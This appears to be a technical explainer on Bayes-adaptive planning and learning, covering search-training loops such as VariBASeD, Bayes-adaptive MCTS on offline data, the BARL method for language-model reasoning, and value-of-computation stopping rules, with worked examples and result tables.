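A trained network can guide a search, and the search's results can then train the network. AlphaZero made this loop well known. Its policy network suggests promising moves for the search to concentrate on, and its value network estimates the outcome from each position the search reaches, so the search doesn't have to play the game to the end. The search usually chooses better moves than the policy network would alone, so training adjusts the policy network to predict the search's choices. Training also adjusts the value network to predict the results of games, and the next search uses the improved networks.

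The loop of search and training can plan further ahead than any single search in it. In the two-pull bandit, suppose the policy always pulls A, the value estimates reflect that policy, and each search looks only one pull ahead. At the start, the search scores B at 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 and A at 1.10, so it picks A. A search run after a win on B compares 2/3 with 0.55 and picks B, and training then raises the estimated value of that belief to 2/3. The next search from the start scores B at 1.108 and picks it. For this to happen, the agent must sometimes pull B first during training, because otherwise the network is never trained on the beliefs that follow a win.

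### VariBASeD

In an unknown environment, the search has to run over beliefs as well as physical states. De Vries and colleagues built such a loop in 2026 and named it VariBASeD. Like variBAD, it uses an encoder for the belief and decoders to predict what will happen. The policy and value networks take the state and this belief as input. The search uses a set of simulated copies of the agent, called particles:

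1. Every particle starts with the agent's current state and belief.
2. Each particle draws an action from the policy. The learned model supplies a reward and a next state, and the encoder updates the particle's belief.
3. The search gives each particle a weight, which is larger if things went better than the value network expected.
4. It regularly redraws the particles in proportion to their weights, so successful ones multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear.
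5. After a fixed number of steps, the first actions of the surviving particles give the improved policy.

BAMCP avoids belief updates inside its simulations because exact updates can be slow. VariBASeD can update its belief at every step because each update takes only one run of the encoder. The encoder's belief is approximate, so the search also samples environments from it and reweights them by how well they predicted the latest transition. This correction treats the previous belief as exact, so it does not remove errors from earlier steps.

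If the belief is exact and the particles follow the policy, each step multiplies a particle's weight by

$$\exp\big(r + V(s',b') - V(s,b)\big)$$

Exponential weighting favours risky options, even when their average reward is no higher. An option that always gives a reward of 0.5 contributes a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, whereas one that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability contributes $(1+e)/2 \approx 1.86$ on average. De Vries and colleagues therefore compute the weights from the predicted average reward instead of a random sample.

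During training, the agent takes an action from the search's policy and stores the result. The policy network then learns to give the search's actions a higher probability. In theory, the policy that the search aims for is

$$q(a \mid s,b) \propto \pi(a \mid s,b)\, e^{Q(s,b,a)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $Q$ is the value of each action. De Vries and colleagues prove that alternating between exact search and exact copying converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, provided that the first policy gives every action enough probability. Convergence can be slow if actions have similar values. In the two-pull bandit, with correct values of 1.108 and 1.10 and a policy that starts at even odds, one round raises the probability of B to only 50.2 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent takes about 550 rounds, or about 55 if the designer multiplies all rewards by ten.

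They expected search to save time overall, because training on long histories is slow, while a larger search only increases the computation for each decision by a constant factor. They leave open how best to divide computation between planning and training.

They tested VariBASeD on two small problems. In one, the agent has 20 tries to find inputs that give high outputs from an unknown function. In the other, it looks for a hidden goal in a grid over six episodes of ten steps. Each setting used 30 training runs:

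| Task | Smallest search | Largest search | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 8 particles, 1 step ahead | 32 particles, 1 step ahead | Slightly worse |
| Grid | 8 particles, 1 step ahead | 32 particles, 4 steps ahead | Much better |

The grid has states to plan through, so looking further ahead is useful there. But the researchers increased the number of particles and the depth together, so the result does not separate the two effects. For the function task, they suspect that small searches add noise, which makes the agent try more varied inputs and keeps it from settling too early. Performance levelled off quickly in both tasks, then declined slightly.

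RL² did not learn in this setup, so the comparison with it is not very informative. De Vries and colleagues suggest that RL² may have failed because it was trained on a single difficult problem, or because they tuned it badly. The experiments therefore show that more search can help VariBASeD, but not that it outperforms a well-trained agent without search.

### Bayes-adaptive search on recorded data

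When an agent cannot practise in its environment, a designer can run the loop inside models learned from records. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained several neural networks to predict transitions and rewards from the same records. The networks' predictions are similar where there is plenty of data and may differ elsewhere. The agent's belief assigns each network a probability, initially equal for all of them, and the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each transition.

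Predictions weighted by this belief were more accurate than equally weighted ones in 10 of 12 simulated robot tasks. But weighting cannot help where every network is wrong, so the method also subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to how much the networks' estimates of an action's value differ. This discourages the agent from relying on the model where data are scarce.

These tasks have continuous states and actions, so a search cannot list all the possibilities. Each node keeps a short list and adds to it as visits accumulate. If the list grows as the square root of the number of visits, it has about ten entries after 100 visits. BAMCP's method of drawing one environment at the root no longer works here. The search often revisits a next state from the list instead of drawing a new one from the sampled environment, so the environments that reach a node no longer follow the correct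 belief. The new search therefore updates the belief at every node, which takes little computation with only a few networks.

After $E$ simulations to depth $d$, its error in estimating the best value is at most

$$C_0 E^{-\gamma_0} + \gamma^{d} \varepsilon_V$$

where $C_0$ and $\gamma_0$ are positive constants, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest error of the learned value function at the leaves. More simulations shrink the first term but not the second. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $d = 10$, a leaf error of 1 can still contribute 0.60. The bound applies to the learned model with its penalties, not to the real environment.

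The search runs only during training, and the finished agent acts directly from its policy. In the main version, the search generates experience in the learned models, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses that experience to improve the policy. A variant trains the policy to copy the search.

On the 12 robot tasks, the main version had an average score of 80.25, compared with 76.50 for MOBILE, the best rival in the main comparison. A single task accounts for just over half of this lead. In it, a one-legged robot learns to hop from records of random behaviour, and the scores were 31.4 and 8.0. Results from a simulated fusion reactor separate the benefit of the belief from that of the search. The score reflects how closely the controller followed three target quantities, and values nearer zero are better:

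| Method | Belief | Search | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | No | No | −71.0 |
| Belief added | Yes | No | −28.0 |
| Policy copies the search | Yes | Yes | −24.1 |
| Policy learns from the search's experience | Yes | Yes | −20.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the belief. On some targets, the gain from search was small compared with the variation between the three training runs.

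### Training language models to change course

A language model that reasons in writing sometimes abandons one approach and tries another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Markovian* that ordinary reinforcement learning does not reliably encourage this, because a model can score perfectly in training by memorising the answers. When they limited responses to 32 tokens during training, a model learned to give answers without reasoning. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but did worse on new problems.

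A binary tree illustrates the advantage of adapting. The tree has depth $T$, and one of its $2^T$ leaves, chosen at random, holds a reward. From a leaf without a reward, the agent can return to the root. An agent that remembers which leaves it has tried can check them one by one and always finds the reward. According to the theorem, the best memoryless policy finds it with probability $1/2^T$.

The comparison also gives the two agents different numbers of attempts. If $T = 10$, there are 1,024 leaves, and each agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding in a single descent. The proof assumes that a memoryless policy's probabilities of reaching each leaf sum to one. This is true for one descent, or for a deterministic policy that keeps returning to the same leaf, but not for a random policy that can start again. A random memoryless policy with 1,024 descents succeeds 63 per cent of the time.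 Without a limit, it eventually succeeds, after 1,024 descents on average. In this tree, memory only halves that average, to about 512.

The advantage can be exponential when failures are informative. If an agent with memory learned from each wrong leaf which half of the remaining leaves held the reward, it would need about ten descents. A language model isn't memoryless, since its earlier text stays in its input. Zhang and colleagues point out that this text doesn't include the rewards of earlier steps. But their trained model receives no rewards at test time either, so it has to judge from the text whether an approach has failed.

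Their training method, BARL, treats each possible answer to a problem as a hypothesis about the environment. For each training problem, the model writes five solutions, and the hypotheses are their answers plus the correct one. The value of the next reasoning step $a_t$ after text $s_t$ is proportional to

$$\sum_i Q_i(s_t,a_t)\; p(y_i \mid s_t) \prod_{k<t} e^{-\beta |r_k - r_{i,k}|}$$

where $Q_i$ is the step's value if answer $y_i$ is correct, and $p(y_i \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model would now give that answer. The reward $r_k$ is how much step $k$ raised the probability of the correct answer, and $r_{i,k}$ is the corresponding change for $y_i$. A hypothesis loses weight when these differ. With $\beta = 1$, a difference of 0.3 at each of five steps reduces its weight to 22 per cent.

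In a small experiment, an agent had to write one of three symbols three times in a row. The right symbol was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. Ordinary training produced an agent that repeated the training answers. BARL rewarded each new triplet from a list of candidates, and its agent solved the test. It learned faster when the list contained only 000, 111 and 222. That list includes the test answer, so the agent's success depends partly on a prior the designer supplied.

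On mathematics problems, BARL's lead in accuracy was small. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, in per cent. GRPO is a standard method that rewards correct final answers, and the progress method also rewards steps that make the correct answer more likely:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
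| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

The savings in text were larger. When Zhang and colleagues gave the smallest model several attempts at each problem, BARL needed up to 39 per cent fewer tokens than the progress method and 50 per cent fewer than GRPO. BARL's advantage did not come from changing course more often, since the untrained version of this model reconsidered its work more often than the BARL version and was less accurate.

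### The value of computation

VariBASeD's search has a fixed size, whether the decision is easy or hard. A better rule would stop the search when the expected benefit of continuing no longer justifies the extra computation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this idea to work by Matheson and by I. J. Good in 1968. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined an expected value of computation and applied it in medicine. Russell and Wefald developed the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), where *metareasoning* means reasoning about which computations to perform.

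Let $b$ now be the agent's belief about how good its actions are, and $\mu_i(b)$ the expected reward of action $i$. The agent can act now or perform a computation $c$, which has a cost and changes the belief to $b_c$. The best it can expect is

$$W(b) = \max\Big\{\max_i \mu_i(b),\; \max_c \big[\mathbb{E}\,W(b_c) - \text{cost}(c)\big]\Big\}$$

The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the final choice from performing $c$ and continuing optimally, less the cost of all the computation involved:

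$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}\,W(b_c) - \text{cost}(c) - \max_i \mu_i(b)$$

The agent performs the computation with the highest value and acts when no value is positive.

In a variant of the earlier two-armed bandit, the agent makes only one real pull. Before that, it can simulate arm B as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts $\lambda$ from its reward. Each simulation wins with B's true probability $p$. If the agent acts at once, it pulls A and expects 0.55. Simulating B once raises this to 0.608 before subtracting $\lambda$, just as trying B first did for the second pull, so a single simulation is better than acting at once if $\lambda$ is less than 0.058.

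| Simulations so far | Best choice now | Gain from one more simulation | Gain from learning $p$ exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.101 |
| One win | B, 0.667 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| One loss | A, 0.55 | 0 | 0.030 |

If $\lambda$ is 0.03, the agent should simulate once and then act, for an expected total of 0.578. If $\lambda$ is 0.005, the agent should simulate again after a loss, even though one more simulation cannot change its choice. A win would raise B's expected reward only to 0.5, but a second win would raise it to 0.6, so the agent should continue only if the next simulation is a win. It has a 1/6 chance of winning twice and gaining 0.05, which makes the average gain 0.0083. The simulations subtract an average of 0.0067.

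### Why the stopping problem needs approximation

As the example shows, the value of one computation depends on which computations might follow it. Choosing when to stop searching is therefore a sequential decision problem under uncertainty, like exploring an unknown environment.

Hay and colleagues analyse this problem for simulated choices. The one-step rule, which treats each computation as if it were the last, can stop too early but never too late. If this rule would stop now and in every belief the agent could later reach, stopping is optimal. With one known and one uncertain arm, the optimal agent therefore performs at most $q(1-q)/\lambda - 3$ simulations, where $q$ is the known arm's expected reward. In the example with $\lambda = 0.005$, the limit is 46, so backward induction can find the exact rule.

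Other problems have no such limit. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and the other succeeds with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, equally likely at first. A simulated win and a simulated loss for the second action cancel out, leaving the agent as uncertain as before. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, it may be best to continue until wins and losses differ by two. Each pair of simulations cancels with probability 4/9, so the agent is still undecided after 20 simulations about 0.03 per cent of the time. The agent always stops eventually, and its average total penalty is never more than the value of perfect information.

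There is no shortcut like the Gittins index here either, because the best action to examine first can depend on the value of a third action, which a score based on one action alone can't take into account. In an example from Hay and colleagues, the first action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. Examining either uncertain action reveals its exact value but subtracts 0.2 from the total. If the third action is worth 0, the agent should examine the first action first, for an expected total of 1.05, against 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third is worth 1, it should start with the second, for 1.20 against 1.14.

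This also exposes a weakness in the UCT rule that BAMCP uses. UCT's formula comes from bandit problems, where trying a bad arm loses real reward. In a simulation, trying a bad action carries no greater penalty than trying a good one. Hay and colleagues conclude that UCT tries actions with low estimates too rarely, and UCT also has no rule for when to stop searching. Their own rules outperformed bandit rules on one-off decisions and in Go. However, *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) objects that their theory covers only the choice at the root of a search tree, not the whole search.

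For a full search, the belief has to summarise every result so far, and planning over possible future results can take more computation than the original decision. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the resulting regress, in which choosing computations optimally takes substantial computation of its own, which another level of reasoning would have to control. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object more generally to requiring perfect rationality, which agents cannot achieve. In practice, an agent needs a good enough stopping rule that takes little computation.

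### Learned rules for stopping

Such a rule can itself be the product of training. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, start from the observation that the benefit of further computation usually lies between the gain from one more step and the gain from perfect information. Their method estimates the value of computation as a weighted sum:

$$\widehat{\text{VOC}} = w_1 G_{\text{one}} + w_2 G_{\text{all}} + w_3 G_{\text{part}} - w_4\, \text{cost}$$

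$G_{\text{one}}$ is the expected gain if the agent acts immediately after the computation, $G_{\text{all}}$ is the gain from perfect information, and $G_{\text{part}}$ is the gain from perfect information about only the quantities relevant to that computation. The first three weights sum to one, and $w_4$ is at least one, to allow for the cost of later computations. Training sets the weights to maximise average reward on practice problems, minus the cost of computing.

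In the simulation example, after one loss and with $\lambda = 0.005$, the one-step gain is 0 and the gain from perfect information is 0.030. Suppose the trained weights are 0.8 for the one-step gain, 0.2 for the gain from perfect information and 1 for the cost. The estimate would be 0.006 − 0.005 = 0.001, so the agent would correctly continue.

Callaway and colleagues first tested this on an agent that gathers up to 29 pieces of evidence and then predicts one of two outcomes. The agent gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, and backward induction gives the optimal stopping rule. Over a range of penalties for gathering evidence, the learned rule earned at most 5.19 per cent less than the optimal one. The shortfall was largest at the smallest penalty and was not statistically significant at penalties above 0.0025. Where the optimal rule gathered more than one piece of evidence,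 the learned rule earned between 6.78 and 35.8 per cent more than the one-step rule.

They also report near-optimal results for dividing computation among several options and for a small planning task. In a more realistic test, an emergency manager has to choose which simulations of an approaching tornado to run before deciding which cities to evacuate. The learned rule was useful there even after they counted the time spent choosing simulations. These problems are still small, and training takes computation too. Training for the stopping task used 1.25 million practice episodes, 2,500 for each of 500 sets of weights.

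A stopping rule also depends on how well calibrated the agent's uncertainty is. If a network assigns high confidence to a wrong move, the estimated value of further search is close to zero, and the agent acts at once. This could happen in Leela's "forgotten puzzles", although its value network usually rated the correct move above the one its policy network chose. Disagreement between the policy and value networks could therefore be a useful signal to keep searching.

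Designers of software agents have also used this idea without learning a rule. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces. Its design is guided by comparing the benefit and cost of reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results. Some of these steps do more than compute, because a tool that returns information may also click a button and change what is on the screen. The design therefore counts tool calls separately from interactions with the interface.
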